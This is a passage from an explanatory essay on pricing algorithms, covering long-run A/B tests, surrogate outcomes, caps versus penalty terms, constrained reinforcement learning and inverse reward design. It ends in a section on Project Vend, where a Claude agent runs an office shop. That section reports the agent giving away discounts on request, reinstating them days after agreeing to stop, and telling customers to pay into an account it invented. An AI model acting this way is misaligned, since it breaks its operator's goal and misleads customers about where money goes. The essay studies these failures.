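The retailer sold durable goods and rarely offered discounts. It mailed each customer one of two catalogs. According to JCK, a jewelry trade magazine, one had discounts of more than 60% and the other had discounts of 34%. A customer who had bought an item for $100 might see it for less than $40 in the first catalog or $66 in the second.

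Among customers who had previously paid full price, those who received the deeper discounts placed nearly 15% fewer orders, according to Time. In that group, 34% ordered nothing, compared with 27% for the other catalog. The effect was strongest among the firm's most valuable customers, who had bought most recently and at the highest prices.

Some of the drop may have happened simply because people who had just bought a durable item didn't need another, or because others had stocked up during the sale. But the experiment shows that counting only orders from the sale catalog would have left out a substantial later loss.

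It also exposes a gap in the shop's new formula, which penalizes high prices but treats every price cut as a gain in goodwill. A program that reprices every night keeps charging one customer more than the next. To measure the goodwill lost this way, the shop would have to record the price each customer paid and any lower prices that customer saw later.

### What users learn from extra advertising

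Putting up with ads is part of what people give in exchange for using free websites and apps, so adding ads works like a price increase. Google's search advertising team studied how users respond over time. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) call a fall in users' willingness to interact with ads "ads blindness" and a rise "ads sightedness".

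Measuring this requires separating what users have learned from everything else that changes over the same months. One method shows the extra ads to one group every day, and to a second group, which the firm selects anew each day, for that day only. On any day both groups see the same number of ads, in the same season and from the same advertisers, so a difference in their clicks comes from the first group's past exposure.

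In an invented example, the fresh group clicks on 3% of ads after two months and the long-exposed group on 2.7%, so learning has cut clicks by a tenth. If the extra ads raised revenue by 8% at first, revenue is now 1.08 × 0.9 = 0.972 of its old level, a loss of almost 3%.

According to Sigerson and colleagues, Google found that the effects of changing the number of ads follow a simple exponential curve, rising steeply and then leveling off. A curve of this kind has the form

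effect after *t* days = *L* × (1 − *e*^(−*t*/*k*))

*L* is the final effect and *k* sets how slowly it arrives. If *k* is 60 days, a two-week test captures about 21% of the final effect. A firm can estimate *L* from a few months of data, but the estimate is poor if the curve has barely begun to level off. The effects Google measured on mobile phones were still growing after many weeks.

In *Focus on the Long-term*, the blogger glinden (2022) credits this research with persuading Google to halve the number of ads on mobile devices. He explains that extra ads are of lower average quality, so people gradually look at and click on ads less.

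The cohort method is harder to use for prices. If a shop picks a new group of customers to see the higher price each day, many people will see a price of 40 on Monday and 35 on Tuesday, and the change itself may make them angry.

### Twenty-one months at Pandora

Pandora, an American music-streaming service, ran one of the longest experiments of this kind. Between June 2014 and April 2016, it varied the ads heard by almost 35 million listeners (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*).

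Listeners heard three, four or six ad breaks an hour, with one ad per break, two ads per break, or breaks alternating between one and two. Each of the nine combinations went to 1% of listeners, and another 10% served as a control group with Pandora's usual schedule. Everyone kept the same schedule for all 21 months, and new listeners were randomly assigned to the groups.

Pandora didn't always have an ad for each slot, so the busiest schedule delivered about 5.0 ads an hour and the lightest about 2.7. Each extra ad per hour cut total listening time in the final month by 2.1%. About 18% of this fall came from people listening for less time on the days they used the service, 42% from people listening on fewer days, and 40% from people not listening at all that month.

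A 1% increase in ads reduced listening time by about 0.02% after one month and by 0.07% by the end of the experiment. The effect kept growing for 12 to 15 months. In a later experiment on more than seven million Pandora users, *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* also found that listening took more than a year to settle, whereas sales of ad-free subscriptions settled in less than six months. How long a test should run therefore depends on which outcome the firm wants to measure.

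Missing two-thirds of an effect doesn't always lead to the wrong decision. Suppose Pandora raised the number of ads per hour by 10%. The one-month figure implies that listening would fall by 0.2%, so listeners would hear 9.8% more ads in total. The long-run figure implies that listening would fall by 0.7%, so they would hear 9.2% more. If advertisers paid the same for each ad, the increase would look profitable either way. But in the example shop, the short test leads to the wrong price because the eventual loss of goodwill, 100 a week, is twice the gain in profit.

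### Ticket fees at the checkout

StubHub, a ticket resale website, charges a fee on top of the ticket price. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analyzes an experiment in which some users saw the full price while browsing and others saw the fee only after choosing a ticket. Coglode's *Our choices are determined by the information we're shown* reports that the fee was 15% and the test lasted 10 days. For users who saw the fee late, a $100 ticket would become a $115 ticket at the last step.

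According to Deceptive Patterns, a website that collects examples of manipulative design, users who saw the fee late spent about 21% more and were 14% more likely to complete a purchase. This implies that their average purchase was about 6% larger (1.21 ÷ 1.14 ≈ 1.06). That fits the researchers' finding that customers who saw fees late bought better tickets, which accounted for at least 28% of the difference in revenue.

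Blake and colleagues found that the effects of hidden fees persisted beyond the first purchase and appeared even among experienced users, who might be expected to have learned to spot them. Judging by their click data, one reason is that hidden fees make prices hard to compare.

Customers have no reason to leave over a cost they don't notice. A longer test might therefore show healthy retention while customers keep overpaying, much as British insurers kept the customers they charged most. Retention is a poor proxy for trust when a practice succeeds because people don't notice it.

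### Keeping a group on the old terms

The most direct way to measure a slow effect is a long-run holdout, a randomly chosen group that stays on the old terms after everyone else has moved to the new ones. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis explains that platforms such as Facebook withhold all their tested changes from a group of users to measure the changes' combined effect. He and his co-authors used Facebook's group as a ready-made nine-year experiment on advertising.

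A holdout can be cheap. If the example shop moves to 40 but keeps 5% of its customers at 35, it gives up 5% of the extra 50 a week in profit, or 2.5 a week. If 40 turns out to be the worse price in the long run, the holdout lets the shop detect a loss of 50 a week that would otherwise continue indefinitely.

Detecting a small drop in retention takes a large experiment. By a common rule of thumb, a test needs about 6,400 customers in each group to detect a drop in yearly retention from 80% to 78%, and about 25,600 to detect a drop to 79%. The shop sells 50 units a week, which is too few for such a test. Each of Pandora's nine test groups had about 1.8 million listeners. A small firm has to rely on results from larger ones, whose customers may react differently.

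Holdout results also become harder to interpret over time. A platform keeps changing its service during the year, so the final difference between the groups reflects a series of changes, and the firm can't easily tell which of them made customers leave.

### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

A firm that can't wait a year can try to predict the year's result from the first weeks. Medical researchers do something similar when they use tumor size as a stand-in for survival, and they call the early measurement a surrogate. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measurements into one prediction.

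The firm needs two sets of data. Past records show both early and late behavior for ordinary customers. The experiment shows only early behavior, but for customers who saw randomly assigned prices. Let *Y* be the late outcome, such as profit from a customer over the next year. Let *S* be the early outcomes, and *X* what the firm knew about the customer before the test. The surrogate index is the average late outcome, in the past records, of customers with the same *S* and *X*:

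μ(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*]

The estimated long-run effect is the average of μ among customers who got the new price, minus its average among those who got the old one.

Suppose past records show that customers who come back within two weeks bring in 200 over the following year, and the others bring in 80. In a test, 50% come back at a price of 35 and 45% at a price of 40. The index averages 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 80 = 140 at the lower price and 0.45 × 200 + 0.55 × 80 = 134 at the higher one, so the price increase should cost 6 per customer over the year. If the increase brings in 10 more per customer during the test, it still looks worthwhile.

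This calculation depends on three assumptions, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out:

- **Unconfoundedness:** nothing that affects the outcomes also determines who gets which price, once the firm accounts for *X*. Random assignment ensures this.
- **Surrogacy:** among customers with the same early behavior and background, the price they saw makes no further difference to the late outcome.
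- **Comparability:** the link between early and late behavior is the same in the past records as in the experiment.

Surrogacy is the doubtful assumption for pricing. Suppose customers who came back at 40 did so grudgingly and bring in only 150 over the year. The average at the higher price is then 0.45 × 150 + 0.55 × 80 = 111.5, so the increase costs 28.5 per customer instead of 6. The firm has a net loss of 18.5 per customer on a change that looked profitable under the index.

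Comparability can fail if, for example, a rival has opened nearby since the firm collected its records. Customers who don't come back within two weeks might now be worth 40 instead of 80, in which case the predicted loss should have been 8.

Past records can also mislead if they leave out something that affects customers' behavior, such as how far they live from the shop. Customers who live nearby return sooner and spend more over the year. A coupon that brings distant customers back once makes them look like nearby customers in the data, so the firm may overestimate how much they will spend over the year.

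The method can work well. Athey and colleagues applied it to a job-training program in California and found that employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the program's effect over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from waiting the full nine years. Standard errors measure only random noise, though, and Sigerson and colleagues warn that an index can give a narrow range of estimates centered on the wrong number.

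### Checking predictions against long-run results

Pandora's experiment shows that estimates from ordinary records can be badly misleading. Goli and colleagues used standard statistical methods to estimate the effect of ads from the 18 million listeners in the control group, as if there had been no experiment.

| Method | Change in listening time per extra ad per hour |
|---|---|
| Experiment | −2.1% |
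| Comparing listeners who heard more and fewer ads | −3.5% |
| The same, adjusted for age, zip code and past behavior | −6.3% |
| Using differences in advertisers' demand by age and region | −11.5% |

The more elaborate methods did worse. One likely reason is that advertisers limit how often one person hears an ad. People who listen all day run out of ads, so heavy listening lowers the number of ads per hour, and ads look more harmful in the records than they are. A surrogate index is a different method, but one learned from the same kind of records can have the same errors.

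Companies are more optimistic about simple predictions. Sigerson and colleagues cite a study of 200 tests at Netflix, in which the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Researchers at Microsoft found no experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. Workshop participants agreed that such reversals are rare, and that the early effect on the metric a firm cares about is often hard to beat as a predictor of the long-term effect.

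This is good evidence for most changes to a website and weaker evidence for prices. The participants named three kinds of change where reversals are more common, including pricing and games that press players for money and then lose them. They also warned that early revenue may predict later revenue badly when a firm can raise early revenue in ways that reduce engagement. Two months is short too, since Pandora's listeners took more than a year to settle. When Facebook turned off some of its quality filters for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month and lower after two years.

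Long tests are also a selective sample, because teams usually stop an experiment early if its effect is very large. The tests that run for months therefore tend to have moderate effects, and a firm has little long-term data on the price changes that would do the most damage.

Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, analyzed 196 experiments at DoorDash, a food-delivery company. If surrogacy and comparability held, and early and late outcomes were linearly related, customers' behavior and the effects of the tested changes would develop in the same way over time. A statistical test rejected this: if they did develop in the same way, a difference as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 2 times in 100,000.

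One proposed method treats each past experiment as a single observation. It finds the past experiments whose early effects looked most like the new one's, then learns from them how early effects turn into late ones. The researchers trained it on older experiments and tested it on the next 50, using data from days 6 to 19 to predict the effect on day 55. It predicted more accurately than two alternatives that forecast customers' behavior under each version and then took the difference. The researchers had only daily averages, so they couldn't compare it with Athey's index, which needs data on individuals.

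In past experiments, chance can create a false link between early and late effects. If one group happens to contain more big spenders, it will look better on both day 19 and day 55, even if the price had no effect. Sigerson and colleagues show that this biases a simple comparison of the two effects. Hartog and colleagues assume that their groups are large enough to ignore the bias. Splitting each experiment's customers in half, and measuring the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other, removes it.

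Any surrogate becomes less reliable once a program maximizes it, an instance of Goodhart's law. One workshop participant imagined a firm learning that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, and then sending everyone a notification every seven days. A pricing program rewarded for repeat purchases within two weeks could similarly hand out coupons on day 13.

### Costs that no test group contains

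Some harms are too rare for any of these methods to measure. If a pricing practice causes a public scandal once in ten years on average, a two-week test has about a 0.4% chance of including one. Even if a scandal breaks during the test, the control group hears about it too, so comparing the groups would understate the harm. A small test may also carry less risk of scandal than a full launch, since a reporter is less likely to notice a price that only 1% of customers pay.

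Lawsuits also take years to arrive. A test of Wells Fargo's posting order in 2001 would have measured the extra fees within weeks, but not the cost of the lawsuit that customers filed six years later.

StubHub's experiment could not show whether hiding fees was legal, because how much people spend doesn't settle whether a firm misled them. In 2019 Canada's Competition Bureau fined Ticketmaster $4 million plus $500,000 in investigation costs for adding fees late in the purchase, according to *Massive experiment shows why ticket sellers hit you with last-second fees* (2021). In August 2024 the attorney general of Washington, D.C., sued StubHub, alleging that hidden fees and manipulative design misled consumers.

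A firm can still calculate how likely a disaster would have to be to make a practice unprofitable. Raising its price from 35 to 40 earns the example shop an extra 2,600 a year before any loss of goodwill. If a scandal would cost it 100,000, the increase isn't worth making once the yearly chance of a scandal exceeds 2.6%. Lawyers can estimate that chance from cases against similar firms. Surveys can help identify practices that people resent. In one from 1986, most respondents thought it unfair for a store to charge more for snow shovels after a snowstorm. But the estimate will be rough, and the shop may well be unable to tell a 1% risk from a 5% one.

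## Fixed limits and penalty terms in a pricing objective

A firm that has a rough estimate of lost goodwill can build it into the pricing program as a penalty term, a cost that the program subtracts from its objective for each unit of unwanted behavior. Or it can set a hard constraint, like Uber's cap on emergency fares. The two can produce the same price in an ordinary week but very different prices when demand jumps.

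### How a cap and a penalty can agree

Let *f*(*x*) be the objective for a choice *x*, and *g*(*x*) the amount of unwanted behavior that comes with it. The two forms are:

Limit: maximize *f*(*x*) subject to *g*(*x*) ≤ *b*

Penalty: maximize *f*(*x*) − λ × *g*(*x*)

The firm states the limit *b* in the units of the behavior, such as a price or a number of complaints. The penalty weight λ converts that behavior into units of profit.

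In the example shop, weekly profit is (*p* − 20) × (120 − 2*p*), and the unwanted behavior is a high price, so *g* is *p*. As the price rises, profit changes at a rate of 160 − 4*p*. With a cap of 35, the program sets the price at 35, where profit is still growing. With a penalty of 20 for each unit of price, the objective changes at a rate of 140 − 4*p*, which reaches zero at 35, so the program chooses the same price.

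The answers match because profit at a price of 35 is growing by 20 per unit of price. That 20 is the cap's shadow price, the rate at which profit rises as a constraint is loosened. Moving the cap to 36 adds only 18 because profit grows more slowly as the price rises. A cap of 30 has a shadow price of 40, so reproducing it would take a penalty of 40.

This equivalence needs well-behaved curves. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper about training neural networks, prove that the right penalty recovers the best choice under a limit if the problem is convex. For a shop, that roughly means that profit bends steadily downward and harm grows at least in proportion to the price. Otherwise there may be no right penalty. Here is an invented shop that charges a fee for late orders:

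| Late fee | Weekly profit | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 5 | 1,040 | 5 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 10 |

If the owner allows at most five complaints a week, the best fee is 5. No penalty per complaint, whatever its size, makes the program choose that fee. If the penalty is below 10, the program charges the full fee, and if it is above 10, the program charges nothing. At exactly 10, those two choices tie at 1,000, and the fee of 5 scores 990.

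### A sudden shortage

Now let demand in the original shop jump to 240 − 2*p* for a week, with 110 units in stock and no way to get more.

| Rule | Price | Units wanted | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 70 | 100 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Penalty of 20 per unit of price | 65 | 110 | 110 | 4,950 |
| Cap of 35 | 35 | 170 | 110 | 1,650 |

The penalty, which matched the cap the week before, now lowers the price by only 5. At 35 the shop sells all its stock and could sell it all at a higher price, so raising the price by 1 brings in another 110. The cap's shadow price has therefore risen from 20 to 110, but the owner has not changed the penalty.

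Raising the penalty doesn't help much. Any penalty from 20 to just under 110 produces a price of 65. At exactly 110, every price up to 65 scores the same, and above 110 the price drops to the lowest the shop allows. A penalty therefore makes sense only if the owner would accept a much higher price in return for a large enough gain.

The cap holds the price at 35 but leaves 60 units of demand unserved, and it doesn't determine which buyers go without. The shop earns 3,300 less than under the penalty. If the 110 units go to the buyers who value them most, all of that money stays with customers, who each pay 30 less. If the units go to buyers at random, the average buyer values a unit at 77.50 instead of 92.50, and 1,650 of value is lost. *Rationed price controls and “prices versus quantities”* (2022) works through an example with inefficient rationing and finds that the best pure price control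 is always above the price at which expected demand and supply intersect.

An owner can also choose something in between, such as subtracting 5 × (*p* − 35)² from the objective whenever the price exceeds 35. This would give a price of about 36.40 in an ordinary week and 46 in the shortage. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties like this, which apply only to the violation, from their criticism of fixed penalties. At 46 the shop still can't serve 38 units of demand, so it also needs a rationing rule, such as one unit per customer.

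### Penalties that adjust during learning

The owner doesn't have to know the shadow price in advance, because a program can learn it. Researchers usually model this as a constrained Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the program repeatedly observes a state (stock, day of the week), chooses an action (a price) and receives a reward (profit), and the state then changes. The constrained version adds a cost, such as complaints, and a budget *b* for its total. The program looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost stays within *b*.

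The Lagrangian method turns the budget back into a penalty. The program searches for

max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of E[total reward − λ × (total cost − *b*)]

The minimizing λ is zero when a policy stays within the budget, so the penalty vanishes, but it grows without bound when the policy exceeds the budget, which makes the policy worthless. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) describes a procedure in which the policy adapts quickly to the current λ while λ rises slowly until the policy meets the budget.

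In the shop, let the program start with no penalty and each week add twice the amount by which the price exceeded 35.

| Week | Penalty | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 37.50 |
| 3 | 15 | 36.25 |
| 4 | 17.50 | 35.63 |

The penalty approaches 20 and the price approaches the limit of 35, although the owner supplied only the limit. But the price is above the limit in all of these weeks. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) lists such violations among the method's problems. A program can break a limit harmlessly while learning in a simulator, but not while learning on real customers.

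Suppose the shortage arrives when the penalty has nearly reached 20, demand stays high, and the shop never sells below cost. The price goes to 65 for two weeks while the penalty climbs to about 140, and then the price drops to 20. After that, the price cycles through 65, 20 and 20, which averages exactly 35, although no customer ever pays 35. Ramirez and colleagues report that the plain method also fails to converge on one of their simple problems, and that damping the penalty updates fixes this.

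### Why an average limit allows the worst cases

Limits in these models normally apply to expected totals. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) says the Lagrangian method converges to the best policy given unlimited data, because constrained decision processes have no duality gap. Adjusting the penalty can therefore achieve as much as enforcing the limit directly.

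This result differs from the late-fee example, where no penalty worked, because a policy can randomize. Charging no fee in half the weeks and the full fee in the others gives five complaints a week on average and a profit of 1,050, more than the 1,040 from a steady fee of 5, but it breaks the owner's weekly limit half the time.

Prices can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the shortage lasts one week in ten, and the shop limits its average price over the ten weeks to 35. The most profitable plan charges 31.67 in the nine ordinary weeks and 65 in the shortage, which averages 35. It earns 10,900, compared with 8,400 for a steady 35. Small discounts in ordinary weeks offset a very high price in the week when people can least refuse it. A limit on the average price across customers has the same weakness, since it would let an insurer charge loyal customers more as long as it charged the others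 less.

*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a more general kind of limit, on the distribution of outcomes. A shop could require that no more than one year in a hundred contains three weeks with a price above 50. Such limits are harder to learn to meet, because the program may need to track a running total as well as the current state. In this example, it has to count the weeks so far that year with a price above 50.

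### Limits on every price

The safest option is to check each price before it reaches a customer and replace anything above 35 with 35. Ramirez and colleagues recommend enforcing a limit directly whenever the problem's structure makes this easy, and a cap on one price is very easy to enforce. The price then stays within the limit throughout learning as well as at the end.

Some limits link prices to one another. Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei proposed a fairness limit under which the gap between the prices that two groups of customers pay may not exceed a set fraction of the gap that would exist if the firm priced each group freely. *Fairness-aware Online Price Discrimination with Nonparametric Demand Models* (2021) adopts this limit for a seller who doesn't yet know how demand responds to price and must obey the limit in every period while learning this.

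The insurer's most profitable renewal prices were £350 for Ann and £425 for Ben, the two customers who each cost it £300. If the gap between their prices can be at most £25, a third of what it was, the most profitable prices are about £364 for Ann and £389 for Ben. If no gap is allowed, both pay the single price of £371.

A relative limit is looser for firms that would discriminate more. If the unconstrained gap were £150, a limit of one third would allow a gap of £50. The same paper mentions an alternative that restricts the gap to a fixed amount. This avoids the problem and doesn't require the firm to estimate its unconstrained prices, but someone still has to choose the amount.

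A pricing program can't directly check every interest of the firm. For example, nobody can observe at the moment of sale whether a customer will leave next year, so a limit on lost customers has to rely on predictions or averages.

### The case for stating a level

Ramirez and colleagues argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. One practical reason is that a penalty coefficient sets a trade-off rather than a level, so finding one that produces the desired level takes trial and error. In one experiment, they wanted to remove half of a neural network's parameters, and it took seven training runs to find a suitable penalty, while a constrained method can reach the target in one.

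In another experiment, the average predicted probability of a class had to be at least 70%. None of 20 penalties spanning six orders of magnitude met this requirement. The Lagrangian method met it with 15 of 20 settings on the same grid and reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the penalty that came closest to meeting it. The paper acknowledges that a finer search might have found a working penalty.

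These were small experiments on neural networks, and tuning matters less for a shop that can recompute its price in a second. The point about accountability applies better to the shop. Lowering its penalty from 20 to 12 raises the price from 35 to 37 but looks like routine tuning, whereas raising a cap from 35 to 37 is a visible decision that somebody has to defend. An auditor can also check whether the price stays within a stated cap.

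The paper considers objections to using constraints instead of fixed penalties. A penalty may fit better when no clear threshold exists, and it may work well enough. Constrained methods can oscillate, and a limit that holds on past data can fail on new data. The paper answers that fixed penalties have the same trouble with new data, and that the difficulties with constrained methods are a reason to improve them. It accepts the objection about thresholds, which is the one that matters for pricing. Goodwill doesn't vanish when a price rises from 35 to 35.01, so a firm that never charges more than 35 will sometimes give up revenue worth more than the goodwill it would lose.

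### When a penalty beats a limit

Economists have a formula for this choice. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, a 1974 article, imagines a planner who can either order a producer to make a certain amount of something or name a price and let the producer decide. Under complete certainty the two are equivalent. When the planner is unsure of the producer's costs, the advantage of naming a price is approximately

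Δ = σ² × (*C*″ + *B*″) ÷ (2 × *C*″²)

Here σ² is the variance of the producer's marginal cost, *C*″ is how fast marginal cost rises, and *B*″ is the slope of marginal benefit, which is zero or negative.

In the shop example, the quantity produced is restraint, meaning how far the price stays below the most profitable one. Its cost is lost profit, which gives *C*″ = 4, and its benefit is the goodwill it saves. Suppose weekly demand is equally likely to be 8 units above or below normal, so σ² is 64. If each unit increase in price always loses 20 in goodwill, *B*″ is zero and Δ is 8. The penalty moves the price to 37 in busy weeks and 33 in quiet ones, and leaves the shop 8 a week better off than a cap that holds the price at 35. But if the damage accelerates as the price rises, with *B*″ = −12, Δ is −16 and the shop is 16 a week better off with the cap.

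Limits therefore suit harms that get sharply worse past some point. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Setting a price for planes would leave the number uncertain, and too few would be disastrous.

He adds that the case for limits is stronger when restraint is most costly at the times it is most valuable. This happens in an emergency on a ride-hailing app, when demand and public anger at high fares rise together. If the goodwill cost in the shop is 28 per unit of price in busy weeks and 12 in quiet ones, the cap does better by 8 a week, even though the damage doesn't accelerate as the price rises.

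The advantage of a penalty over a fixed limit grows with the number of independent producers. Similarly, a retailer with thousands of products could apply the same penalty to all of them, and prices would fall most where lowering them costs little profit. Setting a separate cap for each product would require thousands of good guesses.

### When people treat a fine as a price

*Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984) distinguishes a price, which people pay for something the law permits, from a sanction, which punishes something it forbids. According to a summary on the teaching site Living Economics, a person's costs jump on entering the forbidden zone. The jump reinforces most people's tendency to obey a reasonable rule, so choosing the right standard may matter more than the exact size of the penalty. But some people treat a sanction as a price and discount it according to the chance of getting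 caught.

A program with a fine in its objective breaks the rule whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected fine. If a hidden charge earns 50,000 and there is a 10% chance of a 200,000 fine, the expected fine is 20,000 and the program adds the charge. A fixed penalty for crossing a limit also works only while the gain is smaller than the penalty. Suppose a shop's program has a penalty of 100 for any week with a price above 35. In ordinary weeks it keeps the price at 35, because going to 40 would gain only 50. In a shortage, going to 70 gains 3,350, so the program raises the price.

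Attaching a penalty to bad behavior can also change how people see it. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. From week 5 through week 16, six randomly chosen centers fined parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) for picking up a child more than ten minutes late.

| Late pickups per center per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
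|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with a fine in weeks 5–16 | 8 | 16 | 19 |
| Four centers without a fine | 10 | 9 | 8 |

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say their data can't rule out either. Parents may have feared some unspecified consequence until the fine showed them the worst that would happen. Or they may have seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they shouldn't abuse and, once there was a fine, as a service they could buy. They also point out that a large enough fine would eventually have reduced lateness.

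*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment at ten centers and got the same result, and this time lateness rose significantly further after the fine ended. But *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2020), which used a survey, found that fines deterred respondents, who went back to their original behavior once the fines ended. A survey can't settle what people would do at a real day-care center, but the disagreement suggests that the effect depends on the setting.

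A pricing program feels no guilt, so it treats a penalty as a price from the start, as the parents in the day-care studies came to do after they were fined. The studies may be more relevant to the people who run the program. A manager who would never decide to overcharge customers in a shortage might be comfortable approving a program that counts goodwill at 20 per unit of price. This is a guess, since none of the studies tested managers.

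### Matching the form to the interest

Ramirez and colleagues suggest asking first whether something is a preference or a requirement. For the interests that a pricing objective tends to omit, the answers might look like this:

| Interest | Suitable form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Limit on every price, set well inside the legal line | A fine in the objective lets the program buy its way past the law |
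| Safety in emergencies | Limit on every price, plus an alert to staff | The harm rises sharply, and at the same time as demand |
| Trust | Penalty based on measured losses, plus a cap on untested prices | The harm may grow gradually in the tested range, but nobody knows what happens beyond it |
| Margin | Part of the objective, with a floor | Small losses can be worthwhile, but a program can repeat them thousands of times |

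A limit also has to be something the program can compute. The UK's renewal rule is fairly easy to code because it compares two prices that the insurer already sets. New York's gouging law is harder to code, so somebody has to choose a number for the program to use. Other legal limits restrict a program's inputs rather than its prices, such as the ban on most uses of competitors' confidential data in rent software. An instruction to a language model not to overcharge isn't enforced unless separate software checks the price.

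### How people and programs get around limits

A limit applies only to what it specifies. If the shop's program also sets a delivery fee, it can charge 35 for the product and 5 for delivery. Customers who care only about the total will buy 40 units, and the shop will earn the full 800 as if it had no cap. A penalty on the listed price can be avoided in the same way. The owner can prevent this by limiting the total that a customer pays, but a firm can also redefine the product, as some insurers do by renaming their policies.

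People can also manipulate a limit before it takes effect. Weitzman points out that producers have an incentive to distort information while the planner is still deciding, whichever form of control the planner uses. A sales team that wants a cap of 40 has a reason to exaggerate what a cap of 35 would cost. The facts are harder to disguise afterward if the planner can monitor actual results. He also mentions that a pass-or-fail check can be much cheaper than measuring on a continuous scale, which favors limits.

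The shadow price is useful for monitoring. A shop that records it every night will see it near 20 in ordinary weeks and at 110 in the shortage. Staff who notice the jump can find out whether the cause is a concert or an evacuation. If the shadow price creeps up over months, the reward for getting around the limit is growing. Similarly, Ramirez and colleagues note that in the Lagrangian method, a penalty that never stops growing often means that no policy can meet the limit.

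### Interests that nobody listed

Limits and penalties protect only the interests that somebody thought of. A crude safeguard for the rest is to limit how fast anything can change. If the shop can't raise its price by more than 5 a week, it needs six weeks to get from 35 to 65, and somebody may object during that time.

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose a more ambitious method that treats the stated objective as evidence of what the designer wanted. In their example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her objective omits lava because she doesn't think of it, so a robot that follows the objective literally may drive straight through lava.

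Their robot reasons in three steps:

1. It assumes that Alice picked her objective because it led to good behavior in the settings she had in mind. Formally, the probability that she would write a given objective is proportional to exp(β × the true value of the behavior that the objective produces in those settings), where β is how good she is at writing objectives.
2. It uses Bayes' rule to work backward to what she might really want. An objective that punishes lava would have led to the same behavior in her lava-free tests, so it is as likely as the one she wrote.
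3. It takes the route that does best under the worst of the plausible objectives, which goes around the lava.

The shop's owner is in Alice's position if he tells his program to maximize profit after looking only at ordinary weeks, when the best price is 40. He might want profit alone, or profit minus 200 for every unit of price above 40. Both objectives fit what he wrote, because both lead to a price of 40 in every week he looked at. In the shortage, profit alone leads to a price of 70, while the other objective still leads to 40. A program that guards against the worst case charges 40.

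Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated grid maps in which 5% of the squares were lava. The robot using the method entered lava less often than one that followed the objective literally, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. Both robots did worse when the objective depended on a classifier that had categories only for grass, dirt and targets. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for a target. The robot using the method had to reason about terrain that the classifier had already labeled, which made it harder to work out how uncertain to be.

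The maps were small, and the method assumes that the true objective is a weighted sum of features the robot can observe. The method avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. If the shortage comes from a harmless fad and the owner would want to charge 70, the cautious price of 40 costs him 2,800 in a week.

Asking him would be better, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such questions to be key. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the system asks the user about situations where it is very uncertain. But the answers depend on the judgment of the person who gives them, and Uber's staff in Sydney at first defended the surge.

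The method also can't guard against a danger that doesn't show up in the program's data. If the inputs to Uber's program on the night of the London Bridge attack looked like an ordinary Saturday's, inverse reward design would not have made the program more cautious.

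## Language-model agents running real shops

A language-model agent is a language model that has tools, such as email, payments and price controls, and takes many steps by itself. Unlike a pricing program, it gets its goal in words, through standing instructions called a system prompt. Its training and customers' messages also affect its behavior, so it can pursue a different goal even when the firm gives it a sensible one.

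### An office shop run by Claude

In 2025 Anthropic had one of its Claude language models run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic ran the experiment, called Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, had to run the shop at a profit and avoid bankruptcy.

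Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, searched the web for suppliers and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging app. It kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius. The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave.

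The shop lost money, most steeply on metal cubes. An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others then wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them for less than it had paid.

Claudius also gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, including 25% off for Anthropic employees. With that discount, an item that costs the shop $8 and normally sells for $10 brings in $7.50, a loss of 50 cents. When an employee pointed out that 99% of the customers worked at Anthropic, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

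Claudius had the right target but gave money away, whereas in the five pricing cases someone pursued a target too hard. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. This fits Wang and Huang's model, in which an agent works partly for its score and partly for aims it absorbed in training.

Some of the losses came from incompetence rather than eagerness to please. When a customer offered Claudius $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. Buying the drinks would have pleased the customer and earned $85. For a time, Claudius also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

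### Fifty dollars of credit for one dollar

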